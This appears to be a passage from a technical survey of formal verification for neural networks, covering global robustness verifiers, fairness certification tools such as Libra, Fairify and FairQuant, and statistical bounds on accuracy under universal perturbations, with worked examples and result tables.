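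Suppose, for example, that the output is ReLU(p − q) + p + q, and p and q may each rise or fall by up to 0.1 between the runs. If both rise by 0.1, then d = 0, but the relaxation still allows the ReLU's output to rise by 0.1, so the bound on the change in the output is 0.3. Splitting on the sign of d lowers the bound to the true maximum, 0.2, with only two cases. If d is positive, the ReLU's output rises by at most d, so the total rises by at most twice the change in p, which is 0.2. If d is negative, the ReLU's output cannot rise, so the total again rises by at most 0.2. Splitting the ReLU in only one of the runs leaves the bound at 0.3, because the ReLU in the other run can still change sign. Splitting it in both runs gives the exact answer but needs four cases.

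SABRE chooses which difference to split by estimating how much each split would tighten the final bound. Fukuda and colleagues tested it on 817 problems. They ran RaVeN first and used SABRE only where RaVeN failed. For comparison, they built two versions of branch and bound that split individual ReLUs, as RABBit does.

| Networks | Neurons | Problems | Time limit | Solved by RaVeN | Added by SABRE | Added by the better version that splits single ReLUs | SABRE's average time, as a share of the limit |
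|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 305 | 230 | 7 min | 42 | 67 | 12 | 21% |
| MNIST, fully connected | 1,034 | 156 | 10 min | 31 | 54 | 27 | 23% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 9,518 | 156 | 10 min | 23 | 27 | 8 | 66% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,862 | 158 | 30–120 min | 10 | 23 | 31 | 47% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 6,287 | 117 | 30–120 min | 9 | 33 | 24 | 39% |

RaVeN solved 115 problems, or 14%. SABRE solved another 204, raising the total to 39%. Choosing the differences at random added only 116, so choosing them well accounts for much of SABRE's gain.

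On CIFAR-10, splitting individual ReLUs worked better overall, but the result depended on how far apart the two inputs could be. When they could differ by 1/256 per pixel, SABRE added 5 problems and each of the other versions added 16. At 3/256, SABRE added 8 and the others added 4 each. Fukuda and colleagues explain that the CIFAR-10 network has many ReLUs that can change sign, and that each split on a small difference tightens the bounds only slightly.

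SABRE also remains incomplete no matter how long it runs. Knowing that d is positive only narrows D to between 0 and d, whereas splitting the ReLU in both runs determines D exactly. Fukuda and colleagues suggest combining the two ways of splitting but have not yet worked out when to switch between them.

In the image problems, both inputs can vary, but only within a box around one given image. The box has a radius between 2/256 and 12/256, and the proof covers every pair within it that is at most 1/256 to 3/256 apart. Only the ACAS Xu problems use wide operating ranges.

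### Requiring agreement only when confidence is high

A tolerance on scores does not directly guarantee the decision. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, the 2024 work by Athavale and colleagues, does guarantee it, but only near inputs that the network classifies with high confidence:

for all x, x′: if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and conf(x) > κ, then N gives x and x′ the same class.

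The confidence conf(x) is the largest probability that the softmax function computes from the scores. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results, so the probabilities add up to 1. A chain of small steps from a cat to a lorry no longer forces both into one class, because the class may change where the confidence is κ or lower.

Athavale and colleagues check the condition on a product network with Marabou, a complete verifier. Marabou accepts only functions made of straight pieces, so they have to approximate softmax. Let m be the highest score minus the second highest. The confidence is close to 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ) if all other scores are very low, and it is 1/(1 + (n − 1)e⁻ᵐ) if all n − 1 rivals tie for second place. All other cases lie between these two. With three classes and m = 2, for example, the confidence is between 0.79 and 0.88. (The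 published formula for the lower bound adds log(n − 1) to m where it should subtract it, but the error term that follows is correct.)

The gap between the two bounds is at most

(n − 2)/(√(n − 1) + 1)².

This error is 0 for two classes, 0.17 for three, 0.33 for five and 0.5 for ten. Replacing the curve 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ) with 35 straight segments adds a small error. To certify a threshold κ, Athavale and colleagues subtract the total error from κ and check the condition at the lower threshold, using the lower bound as the confidence. Because the error grows with the number of classes, they limit the method to networks with two to five classes.

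They tested networks with at most 50 neurons on four datasets. For German Credit, which separates good from bad credit risks, Marabou found counterexamples at thresholds below 0.7 and proved robustness above 0.75, even for large ε. A binary search found the threshold of 0.75 in 45 seconds. The other three networks predict income (Adult), passing the bar exam (Law) and reoffending (COMPAS). Marabou proved all three robust at thresholds above 0.5, taking at most 50 seconds per query.

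Athavale and colleagues checked whether ethnicity could change the answer of the COMPAS network, which has three classes, and the error term affected the result. At a confidence threshold of 0.999, Marabou proved in almost three hours that it could not. At 0.99, Marabou found a counterexample whose actual confidence was 0.969. The network is therefore unfair at thresholds below 0.969 and fair above 0.999, but whether it is fair between those values is unresolved.

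*Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2024) avoids softmax by using m itself as the confidence. Its verifier, VHAGaR, computes the smallest threshold above which a given perturbation can never change the class. It encodes both runs in one mixed-integer program. Each counterexample raises the lower limit on the threshold, and each proof reduces the upper limit. On image classifiers for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the average gap between the limits after three hours was 1.9, compared with 154.7 for Marabou.

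In one experiment the perturbation blackened a 3 × 3 square in the centre of an image, and VHAGaR found the exact threshold above which no image of a 2 could be reclassified as a 3. Searches based on the dataset or on random images found violations only up to about a third of that threshold, so such searches can greatly underestimate the worst case. However, VHAGaR covers every possible image, including meaningless noise, so the worst case may be an image that no camera would produce.

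### Carrying both inputs through the network together

In *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) replace the exact search with a faster approximation, in a tool called TwoSafe. A zonotope describes a set of values as a centre plus multiples of several parameters, each ranging from −1 to 1. An affine layer transforms a zonotope exactly, and each ReLU whose input can be either positive or negative adds a parameter for the approximation error. TwoSafe carries three zonotopes through the layers, one for each of the two runs and one for the difference between the runs.

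The inputs need a careful description. If a coordinate lies between 0 and 1 and ε is 0.1, TwoSafe writes its values in the two runs as

x = 0.5 + 0.45s + 0.05a, y = 0.5 + 0.45s + 0.05b.

The parameter s moves both inputs together, while a and b each move one input slightly. The inputs differ by 0.05(a − b), which never exceeds 0.1. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues call this a differential halo zonotope, and they proved in the proof assistant Isabelle that it contains exactly the permitted pairs. Simpler descriptions also include pairs that are not permitted. Writing y as x + 0.1a would let y reach 1.1, outside the domain, and giving each input its own parameter would allow a difference of 1.

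When the bounds are too loose, TwoSafe splits the range of a parameter s. Splitting s at 0 produces two overlapping pieces, which cover inputs from 0 to 0.55 and from 0.45 to 1. Every permitted pair lies within at least one piece. Splitting the input domain at 0.5 would miss pairs such as 0.48 and 0.52, which lie on opposite sides.

For each pair of different classes, a linear program then checks whether the bounds allow one class to win confidently in the first run and the other in the second. The program tests for confidence by requiring m to exceed ln(κ/(1 − κ)), about 2.2 for κ = 0.9, because any confidence above κ meets this condition. This test includes every confident input and possibly some others, so the proof is sound without a correction to the threshold.

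TwoSafe can also prove a weaker, symmetric condition, in which the classes must agree only if the confidence exceeds κ for both inputs. Suppose a network classifies an image as a dog with confidence 0.95, and a slightly altered copy as a cat with confidence 0.6. With κ = 0.8, this violates the 2024 condition, now called asymmetric, but not the symmetric one. The symmetric condition suits a system that refers uncertain cases to a person. If the network outputs ⊥ whenever its confidence is κ or lower, the condition is equivalent to global robustness with ⊥ as an extra class.

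The table gives the lowest threshold at which TwoSafe found a proof within the two-hour time limit. The lowest threshold tested was 0.6.

| Network | Inputs | ReLUs | ε | Asymmetric | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law (bar exam) | 4 | 7 | 0.1 | 0.6 (1.5 s) | 0.6 (2 s) |
| LHC (particle type) | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 0.9 (0.7 s) | 0.8 (58 s) |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft) | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.7 (6,742 s) | 0.6 (6,914 s) |
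| HAR (human activity) | 561 | 500 | 0.001 | 0.6 (1.4 s) | 0.6 (11 s) |
| HAR (human activity) | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.99 (2.5 s) | 0.9 (11 s) |

TwoSafe proved the asymmetric condition in 12 of the 20 combinations of network, ε and threshold. It proved the symmetric condition in 15 and found a genuine counterexample in one more. The 2024 method proved only the two Law cases. On the larger networks it ran out of time or memory, or reported spurious counterexamples.

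A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. HAR has the most inputs and ReLUs, but TwoSafe proved its properties without splitting. HAR's developers had trained it with a penalty on large weights, which can make verification easier. For ACAS Xu, which has six hidden layers, the symmetric proof at 0.6 needed 168,798 splits. That proof covers only a small part of the aircraft's possible situations, since three of the five inputs range over intervals no wider than 0.08.

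### Networks that are rarely confident

A network can satisfy a confidence condition without being robust in any useful sense. Dividing all its scores by 1,000 is enough, as it is for a tolerance on scores. If no margin of a two-class network exceeded 10 before the division, none exceeds 0.01 after it, so the confidence never rises above 0.503. The network then satisfies both conditions at a threshold of 0.51 for every ε, however erratic its decisions are.

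Athavale and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that networks with low confidence can pass in this way. They treat this as a problem of calibration, the match between a network's confidence and its accuracy, which other researchers work on separately. But calibration does not fully solve it. A well-calibrated network's average confidence equals its accuracy, so the German Credit network, with an accuracy of 0.71, would have an average confidence below the 0.75 at which its proofs begin. The certificate might then leave out a large share of the applicants.

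Very low thresholds have the opposite problem. The confidence of a two-class network is never below 0.5, so a threshold just above 0.5 excludes only near-ties, and the chain argument applies almost in full. A network that passes must either give the same answer to nearly everyone with the same categorical features, or have scores that hardly change near the boundary. This makes the proofs for the Adult and Law networks less impressive. The networks' accuracies, 0.77 and 0.94, are about what a network would get by giving everyone the same answer, since about 76% of the people in the Adult data earn $50,000 or less and about 95% of the law students pass the bar exam.

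Athavale, Teuber and colleagues looked for at least one input with confidence above the threshold for each network in TwoSafe. They found one for every network except ACAS Xu, so the ACAS Xu proofs, which are the slowest in their table, may cover no input. For the symmetric condition, finding one confident input is also weak evidence that a proof is informative, because a network that is only ever confident about a single class satisfies the condition automatically. Raising the threshold makes proofs faster but less informative, because fewer inputs remain to check. For ACAS Xu, raising it from 0.7 to 0.99 cut the symmetric proof from 6,355 to 146 seconds.

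Neither paper reports how many real inputs exceed the threshold. A user would need that figure, and the accuracy on those inputs, to know how much of the network's behavior on real inputs the certificate covers.

Leino and colleagues' networks, which have an extra class, replace the confidence threshold with a robustness check on each answer. The check compares the margin with a limit on how fast the scores can change, so an answer that passes is robust by itself. This guarantee depends on the code that performs the check. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) showed that earlier implementations were unsound in ways an attacker could exploit. Some relied on power iteration, an approximation that can underestimate how much a layer magnifies a change in its input. Tobler and colleagues wrote a new version in Dafny,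 a programming language with built-in support for proofs, and verified that the code is sound.

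## Proofs that a protected attribute does not change the decision

Classifiers of loan applications or criminal records typically have between 6 and 25 inputs, compared with hundreds or thousands for image classifiers. With so few inputs, a verifier can split the whole input domain into parts and examine them one by one. Most verifiers for these smaller domains try to prove dependency fairness, which requires that changing the protected attribute, with all other features fixed, never changes the decision.

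Ordinary training rarely produces a network with this property. *Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) collected 25 networks that predict income, credit risk or the response to a bank's marketing, most of them from the data-science site Kaggle. *FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) found counterexamples in all 25. Since verifiers nearly always find a network unfair, several also measure how much of the domain they can prove fair.

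### Working backwards from the decision

*Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks* (Urban, Christakis and colleagues, 2019) describes Libra, a verifier that works backward from each decision to the inputs that lead to it, then drops the protected attribute from the description of those inputs. Suppose a bank refuses loans above $10,000 to people over 60 and approves all other loans. Without age, "refuse" covers amounts above $10,000 and "approve" covers every amount. These overlap above $10,000, so people who ask for the same amount in that range can get different decisions because of their age.

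Splitting every ReLU into its two cases during the backward analysis would take too long, but within a small part of the input domain, many ReLUs stay in one case. Libra therefore first runs a fast forward analysis that splits the domain until few enough ReLUs remain undecided in each part. It never splits the protected attribute, so every part contains people with every value of that attribute.

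Urban and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has four ReLUs and two inputs, loan amount and age, each scaled to between 0 and 1. They allow at most two undecided ReLUs per part and no part narrower than 0.25.

- For amounts from 0 to 0.5, only one ReLU is undecided. The backward analysis proves that age never matters.
- For amounts from 0.5 to 0.75, two are undecided. The backward analysis finds that age can change the decision above 0.54.
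- For amounts from 0.75 to 1, too many are undecided and the part is too narrow to split, so Libra leaves it out.

Libra has then proved 54% of the domain fair, found bias in 21% and left 25% unanalysed. The 21% includes people of every age who ask for those amounts, not only those the network refuses. In larger networks the biased regions have complicated shapes, and Libra estimates their size by drawing a box around each, so the biased share it reports can be too high.

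To test whether Libra detects bias, Urban and colleagues first removed the effect of age from German Credit, a dataset that rates people as good or bad credit risks. They kept only the people with the most common value for age and copied them for every other value. In a second version, they gave bad ratings to randomly chosen people aged 60 or over who asked for more than €1,000. They trained eight networks with 20 hidden neurons on each version. For requests above €1,000, Libra found bias in a median of 23.4% of the domain for networks trained on the second version, but also in 6.7% for those trained on the first. Networks can therefore discriminate by age even if age has no effect on the ratings in their training data. With the fastest forward analysis, Libra took a median of 5 minutes to analyze these requests for the first version and 16 for the second, but almost seven hours for the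 slowest network.

Here, "bias" means only that the decision depends on the chosen feature. For networks that predict reoffending from the COMPAS records, Urban and colleagues asked whether the number of previous offences affected the predictions for white defendants. It did in about 18% of that group's part of the domain, even when the training data contained no racial bias. They regard this dependence as intended, because previous offences are a reason to predict a higher risk.

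Libra's coverage falls quickly as networks grow. On Adult, the income dataset, it analysed 99.9% of the domain for a network with 20 hidden neurons, 61% for 80 and 24% for 320, and it produced no result within 13 hours for 1,280. But the size of the domain matters more than the size of the network. When Urban and colleagues restricted the question to white, single, blue-collar employees of private companies aged 53 or younger, Libra covered 99.9% of this smaller domain in seven minutes, even with 1,280 neurons. The forward analysis was enough for that proof because the network gave everyone in each completed part the same prediction.

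### Removing neurons that stay inactive

Biswas and Rajan's verifier, Fairify, uses Z3, a solver that searches for values satisfying logical and arithmetic constraints. The constraints describe two copies of the network that make different decisions about two people who differ only in the protected attribute. On its own, Z3 settled only one of the 25 networks within 30 hours.

Fairify makes the problem smaller in three steps. It first splits the input domain into parts by dividing the range of each feature, which gave 510 parts for the bank marketing data, 201 for German Credit and 16,000 for Adult. Within each part, it then computes a range for every neuron and removes those whose input is never positive, since they always output 0. Finally, it uses Z3 to check each remaining neuron separately, using only the ranges in the layer before it, and removes those that Z3 proves inactive. In one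 part of the Adult domain, these steps removed 86% of the neurons, and Z3 found a counterexample in 21 seconds.

With 30 minutes per network, Fairify found counterexamples for 19 of the 25 networks. With an hour and smaller parts, it found counterexamples for three more and left three unresolved. It did not prove any network fair over the whole domain. For one German Credit network, it proved 199 of the 201 parts fair and refuted the other two. For the Adult networks, it got through fewer than 5% of the 16,000 parts in 30 minutes.

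If Z3 finds no answer for a part within 100 seconds, Fairify removes more neurons by a rule of thumb. It runs the network on 1,000 random inputs and removes neurons that never became active and whose values differ clearly from those of the active ones. Such a neuron might still become active on another input, so the resulting proof holds only for the pruned network. Biswas and Rajan suggest deploying the pruned network instead of the original. The bank would then have to run a different network for each part of the domain that needed this step, and the proofs for separate parts would no longer be about the same classifier.

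### Comparing the bounds for two groups

Kim and colleagues replace the solver with bounds that are faster to compute. Their example is a network that decides whether to hire someone from an interview score s (1 to 5), a gender g (0 for a woman, 1 for a man) and years of experience e (0 to 5):

h₁ = ReLU(2s + 0.5g + 1.2e), h₂ = ReLU(−0.2s + 0.7g + 0.4e)

output = 0.2h₁ − h₂

The network recommends hiring if the output is positive. There are 30 pairs, each a woman and a man with the same score and experience. FairQuant bounds the output once for all the women in a part of the domain and once for all the men in it. If both ranges are positive or both are negative, the woman and the man in every pair in that part get the same decision. If one range is positive and the other is negative, the two people in every pair get different decisions. Otherwise, FairQuant splits the part in two.

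Over the whole domain, the output ranges from −0.2 to 2.64 for women and from −0.8 to 2.37 for men. Both ranges include positive and negative values, so they neither certify nor refute any pair. FairQuant then splits the interview score, the feature it estimates could change the output most. It calculates this estimate by multiplying the steepest slope by the width of the feature's range. For scores of 4 and 5, both output ranges are positive, which certifies 12 pairs, or 40%. The next split certifies the six pairs with a score of 3. Six of the remaining 12 pairs get different decisions. For example, with a score of 1 and three years of experience, the output is 0.12 for a woman and −0.48 for a man. If FairQuant kept splitting, it would certify 80% of the pairs and refute 20%.

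Kim and colleagues ran FairQuant and Fairify on the same 25 networks and on seven more that they trained on COMPAS. Four of those seven are larger than any of the 25. Each verifier had 30 minutes per network. The table gives the lowest and highest figures for each dataset, as shares of the domain.

| Dataset and attribute | Networks | Hidden neurons | Certified by Fairify | Certified by FairQuant | Refuted by FairQuant | Undecided by FairQuant | FairQuant's time |
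|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing, age | 8 | 18–300 | 1–77% | 84–96% | 0% | 4–16% | 0.4–71 s |
| German Credit, age | 5 | 9–124 | 0–99% | 33–99.8% | 0% | 0.2–67% | 0.3–32 s |
| Adult, gender | 12 | 10–200 | 0–0.6% | 19–91% | 0% | 9–81% | 0.9 s–8 min |
| COMPAS, race | 7 | 24–10,000 | 0–80% | 97–98% | 2–3% | 0% | 0.01–101 s |

FairQuant counts a part as refuted only if every pair in it gets different decisions, so it can find unfairness and still have a zero in the "refuted" column. Once it has split a part at least 15 times, it tries up to ten random pairs, and if one is a counterexample, it stops splitting and leaves the part undecided. It found 71,012 counterexamples in one Adult network this way. Fairify counts a whole part as refuted after one counterexample, which can make a network look worse than it is. On one German Credit network, Fairify found counterexamples in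 194 of the 201 parts and proved six fair, while FairQuant certified 58% of the domain.

The COMPAS domain appears to contain only 625 pairs, because the refuted share for all seven networks equals the number of counterexamples divided by 625. If so, a computer could try them all, and the COMPAS results would be less impressive than they look, even though they look the strongest because FairQuant settled everything for a network with 10,000 neurons.

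Kim and colleagues also gave α,β-CROWN two merged copies of a network, one for each group. The verifier found counterexamples within seconds but did not measure how much of the domain was fair.

### A product network and a training penalty

Khedr and Shoukry's CertiFair runs a complete verifier, PeregriNN, on the product network once for each combination of categorical feature values, such as one occupation, education level and marital status. The certified share is the share of these combinations for which PeregriNN proves that no counterexample exists.

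Ordinary training gave low shares, so Khedr and Shoukry added either a local or a global penalty to training. For each person in the training data, the local penalty applies to the worst prediction among similar people. The global penalty does not depend on the data. Ideally it would be the largest difference in output between any two similar people in the domain, but that is too slow to compute at every training step, so Khedr and Shoukry use a linear upper bound on this difference from the product network.

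In the table, two people count as similar if they differ only in the protected attribute. The networks have two hidden layers of 20 neurons each, or 30 each for German Credit. Law is the dataset of bar exam results.

| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, global penalty | Certified, ordinary training | Certified, local penalty | Certified, global penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 84.6% | 82.3% | 1.8% | 95.3% | 97.9% |
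| German Credit | 75.3% | 72.7% | 14.8% | 82.7% | 92.6% |
| COMPAS | 68.3% | 65.1% | 47.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Law | 87.6% | 84.9% | 34.2% | 86.5% | 70.1% |

The linear bound behind the global penalty covers any two people in the domain, similar or not. If training reduced this bound to zero, as Khedr and Shoukry suppose in one of their propositions, the network would give everyone the same output. To check for this, they measured the share of positive predictions. On Adult it fell only from 20.8% to 18.1%, so the network was not constant. A stronger penalty can still make the network useless. On German Credit, with small differences in numeric features also allowed, raising the penalty's weight from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the certified share from 95% to 100% but reduced accuracy from 73% to 66%, which is below the roughly 70% achieved by calling everyone a good risk.

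The network for Adult also reached 100% when the numeric features could differ slightly. By the chain argument, if these features vary continuously, each combination of categories passes only if everyone in it gets the same prediction. The certified network can therefore predict income from occupation or education, but not from age or working hours.

### People who do not exist

A proof that a network is fair over the whole domain covers every real applicant, even if the domain also contains impossible people. Such people do affect counterexamples and percentages, however. Biswas and Rajan illustrate a counterexample with a pair of 89-year-olds who work 59 hours a week. Limiting each feature to a plausible range would not exclude them, because each value is possible and only the combination is odd.

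By default, Libra and FairQuant weight each part of the domain by its size, as if every combination of features were equally common. The domain for one German Credit network contains more than 435 trillion individuals, while the dataset describes 1,000 people. FairQuant's certified share of 58% for that network could therefore include nearly all real applicants or very few. CertiFair counts combinations of categories, so a combination shared by thousands of people counts as much as one that nobody has. Urban et al. and Kim et al. both note that their methods can use a realistic distribution instead. The percentage would then depend on how well that distribution matched the real applicants.

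Khedr and Shoukry found no counterexamples for one network near any person in the Adult training data, yet the network passed in only 66% of the category combinations when they checked the whole domain. They conclude that checks around the training data can be misleading. The unfair pairs could also be unlike any real people, in which case the global figure understates how fair the network is in practice.

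The certificates also depend on how the data describe the protected attribute. For COMPAS, Kim and colleagues reduced race to "white" and "non-white", so the network cannot respond directly to the difference between a Black and a Hispanic defendant. It may still treat them differently because of other features that vary between the two groups.

### Networks that never receive the attribute

The same problem arises when a developer leaves out the protected attribute. Suppose 80 of 100 minority applicants live in postcode A, compared with 10 of 100 other applicants, and a bank's network refuses everyone from postcode A and approves everyone else. The network approves 20% of the minority applicants and 90% of the others, yet it satisfies dependency fairness completely because it never receives an applicant's ethnicity.

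This is the main objection to such certificates, because bias through proxies is common. Khedr and Shoukry note in their preprint that researchers have found systems that discriminate in housing, criminal justice and education without explicitly using sensitive attributes. Urban and colleagues give two further reasons not to rely on leaving the attribute out. If the training data contain few women, the network may be less accurate for women whether or not it receives their sex. The attribute is also sometimes needed for a legitimate purpose, such as applying a lending policy that deliberately changes above a certain age.

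Urban and colleagues respond by treating the proxy as the protected attribute. If the auditor chooses postcode, Libra will find that moving an applicant from postcode A to another changes the decision. This works for proxies that someone has identified and that the bank has no good reason to use. It is less suitable for income, which is correlated with sex but also affects whether a borrower can repay. A network that ignored every feature correlated with sex might have little left to base a decision on.

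### Similarity learned from data

Another reply is to let features correlated with the protected attribute vary between similar people, without ignoring them completely. Benussi, Patane and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks*, do this with a distance learned from data. One of their choices is the Mahalanobis distance,

d(x, x′) = √((x − x′)ᵀ S (x − x′)),

where the matrix S determines how much each feature, and each combination of features, contributes. Suppose that income and a postcode index each run from 0 to 1, and that S gives

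d² = (difference in income)² + 0.04 × (difference in postcode index)².

If two applicants count as similar whenever the distance between them is at most 0.2, similar applicants can differ by 0.2 in income, or by the whole range of the postcode index. A network that relies heavily on the postcode will produce very different outputs for some similar applicants, even if ethnicity is not one of its inputs.

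The verifier computes an upper bound on how much the network's predicted probability of a class can differ between two similar people. It puts two copies of the network into one mixed-integer program, with both people's features as variables. The program describes each ReLU exactly, but the final sigmoid function, which turns a score into a probability, is curved, so Benussi and colleagues enclose it between two lines made of straight pieces. With 32 grid points, the error is about 0.00001. A verifier for ordinary robustness can leave out the sigmoid because it never changes which class the network predicts. The fairness verifier needs it because the same difference in scores can mean a large or a small difference in probability.

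The limit on distance is not linear either. The differences it allows form an ellipsoid, which the program replaces with a rotated box around it. With n features, the box also includes pairs up to √n times as far apart as the limit, so the proof covers more pairs than it needs to and the bound may be too high. The solver can stop at any time and still return a valid bound, and Benussi and colleagues limited it to three minutes.

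Benussi and colleagues tested networks with one to four layers of 8 to 64 neurons, all trained without the sensitive features, on Adult, German Credit, a dataset on missed payments and one on violent crime. Once people up to 0.25 apart counted as similar, the bound on the difference between their predicted probabilities exceeded 0.5 for every network. Two probabilities that far apart lie on opposite sides of 0.5, so the verifier could not rule out opposite decisions for similar people. Benussi and colleagues conclude that leaving out the sensitive features is generally not enough. As with any tolerance on scores, a smaller bound would not guarantee equal decisions either.

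Benussi and colleagues also used the program during training. For each person in the training data, it finds the similar person whose output differs most, and training reduces that difference. This took about three hours per network. For networks with more than one hidden layer, it lowered the bound by an average factor of about 79,000 compared with leaving out the sensitive features. Since two probabilities never differ by more than 1, at least one network must have had a bound below 0.000013. That network would give any two people joined by a chain of 1,000 similar people probabilities within 0.013 of each other. Its probabilities would hardly distinguish a safe borrower from a risky one, although it might still separate the classes. The researchers report slightly better accuracy after averaging over the two classes.

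Whether the guarantee is the right one depends on the distance used to measure similarity. Data can show that income is correlated with sex, but not whether a lender may take income into account. Dwork and colleagues wanted the measure to reflect the task and to be public, so that people could debate it. A few weights on named features can serve that purpose. Benussi and colleagues also allow a distance computed by a neural network, which is more flexible but, as they acknowledge, harder to interpret.

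### Causal counterparts

Causal definitions are a third reply, although researchers use "causal" in different ways. Urban and colleagues call the property that Libra checks "causal fairness", but Libra changes the chosen feature and holds the others fixed, so it requires no causal model.

A classifier is counterfactually fair if its decision would have been the same had the applicant belonged to the other group all along. If a female applicant had been male, she might also have had a different occupation or a longer work history, to the extent that her sex influenced these. Kim and colleagues describe dependency fairness as a non-probabilistic form of counterfactual fairness. The two definitions agree if the protected attribute influences none of the other features. If sex influences occupation, a network that uses occupation but never receives the applicant's sex satisfies dependency fairness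 and may still violate counterfactual fairness.

None of the five verifiers computes such counterparts, but Boetius and Leue's construction could handle them if the causal model consisted of affine steps and ReLUs. The generator would take an applicant and return both the applicant and the counterpart. The proof would then depend on the causal model, and the applicants' records alone usually don't determine that model. Two models can fit the records equally well but give the same woman different counterparts, so a network could be fair under one model and unfair under the other.

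## Statistical guarantees for a whole population

Universal robustness and group fairness are usually claims about a population, such as the photographs a camera will take or the people who will apply for a loan next year. Proofs for chosen inputs do not extend to such a population, and proofs over the whole domain do not show how often each kind of input occurs and so give no rates to compare. No finite set of runs can settle these claims with certainty, so some researchers draw inputs at random and accept a small probability of error. Others compute with a mathematical model of the population, and their result is only as accurate as the model.

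### The worst perturbation for a population

Let U(v) be the probability that a network classifies a random input correctly after an attacker adds the perturbation v. The population's worst-case universal accuracy is U(v\*), where v\* is the allowed perturbation that minimizes U. Zeng and colleagues proved a theorem that bounds U(v\*) using a random sample of n inputs.

For any perturbation v, let C(v) be the share of the sample that the verifier's linear bounds prove correct under v. The mixed-integer program finds the smallest value of C(v), which is the certified accuracy A on the sample.

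It seems hard at first to get from A to the population, because the program chooses its perturbation after seeing the sample. A sample normally gives a reliable estimate only for a perturbation chosen beforehand. Among many candidates, some will do unusually well or badly on the sample by chance. The usual remedy is a union bound, which adds up the probabilities of error for all candidates. But the box contains infinitely many perturbations, so using a union bound would require replacing them with a finite grid, and the guarantee would get looser as the number of pixels grew.

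The theorem needs no union bound, because v\* depends only on the network and the population. Nobody knows what v\* is, but it is fixed before anyone draws the sample. The proof has three steps:

1. A is at most C(v\*), because A is the smallest value over all perturbations, including v\*.
2. C(v\*) is an average of n independent zeros and ones, one for each input. With probability at least 1 − ξ, it exceeds its expected value by at most some amount t\*.
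3. The expected value of C(v\*) is at most U(v\*), because the linear bounds are sound.

Together these give U(v\*) ≥ A − t\*. If some perturbation does unusually well against this sample, A comes out too low, which makes the bound weaker but not false. An attacker who claims that a perturbation is universal, however, has to test it on a fresh sample, because a pattern computed on one sample may fool fewer new images.

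Zeng and colleagues take t\* from Bennett's inequality, as the solution of

(1 + 4t) ln(1 + 4t) − 4t = (4/n) ln(1/ξ).

Hoeffding's inequality is simpler and gives t = √(ln(1/ξ)/(2n)), which is slightly smaller for every n. The table shows both losses at 90% confidence, in percentage points.

| Inputs in the sample | Loss in the theorem | Loss with Hoeffding's inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62 | 48 |
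| 20 | 28 | 24 |
| 100 | 11.5 | 10.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| 10,000 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The loss does not depend on the size of the network, the number of pixels or the limit on the perturbation. It also grows slowly as the required confidence rises. With 1,000 inputs, raising the confidence from 90% to 99.9% increases Hoeffding's loss from 3.4 to 5.9 points.

Zeng and colleagues applied the theorem to 1,000 MNIST images and the ordinarily trained Conv-4-layer network, allowing each pixel to change by at most 6/255. They concluded with at least 90% confidence that accuracy on the whole population stays above 84.73% under any shared perturbation. The theorem subtracts 3.47 points from the accuracy certified on the sample, so the verifier must have certified 88.2%. An exact calculation with the binomial distribution would raise the population bound to about 86.8%. The 90% confidence means that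 if many people repeated the procedure with new samples, at most one in ten would get a bound that is too high.

A larger sample can also raise the certified accuracy itself. On sets of 100 images, the same network had an average certified accuracy of 78.7% at this limit, almost ten points less than on the 1,000, because the program can fit its perturbation more closely to a smaller set. However, increasing the sample size cannot make up for loose linear bounds.

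With small sets, the statistical loss can exceed the entire gain from a better verifier. In an appendix, Banerjee and Singh apply the theorem to their verifier RACoon. On ConvSmall, an MNIST network with standard training, RACoon certified an average of 54.0% on sets of 20 images. Subtracting the statistical loss of 27.5 points leaves a bound of 26.5% for the population. With sets of 50 images, the population bound is 34.4%.

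### Averaging over small batches

Verifying a large sample all at once takes a lot of computation. For 1,000 images with ten classes, the program of Zeng and colleagues has 10,000 binary variables, and the methods that relate the runs inside the network have only handled sets of up to 50. It is easier to verify many small batches and average the results.

A random batch's certified accuracy under its own worst perturbation is never higher than its certified accuracy under v\*. The expected value of the latter is at most U(v\*), the population's worst-case accuracy, so the expected result for a batch is also at most U(v\*). Since each result lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality applies to the average over independent batches. With 2,000 batches of five, this average exceeds its expected value by more than 2.4 points with a probability of at most 10%. With a single batch of five, the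 corresponding margin would be about 50 points.

Comparing all the batches at v\* improves this further. The average of the batch results is at most the share of all 10,000 inputs that the bounds prove correct under v\*. Because that share is an average over 10,000 independent inputs, the loss is only 1.1 points. The same reasoning would improve Banerjee and Singh's figures, which average over ten sets of 20 images but subtract the loss for a single set. If the sets were independent, the loss for all 200 images would be about 8 points, and the bound for ConvSmall would rise from 26.5% to about 46%.

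The disadvantage of small batches is that the attacker can use a different perturbation for each one. Suppose that one perturbation fools exactly half of the population, another fools exactly the other half, and no other perturbation has any effect. The worst-case universal accuracy is 50%. In a batch of one, the attacker always succeeds, so the average accuracy is 0%. In a batch of five, the attacker uses the perturbation that fools the majority, and the average accuracy is 31%. It rises to 46% for batches of 100 and 48.7% for batches of 1,000. The loss from sampling depends only on the total number of inputs, so the best batch size is the largest one the verifier can handle precisely.

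In *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations*, Xu and Singh (2024) also average over batches, and they prove that the average is a lower bound for an entire finite dataset. They verified entire test sets in batches of five, which took about 11 hours for CIFAR-10. For a network trained with their method, CITRUS, the certified average over the 10,000 test images was 39.88% at a perturbation limit of 8/255. If those images are independent draws from a population, subtracting 1.1 points gives a lower bound of about 38.8% for the population, with 90% confidence.

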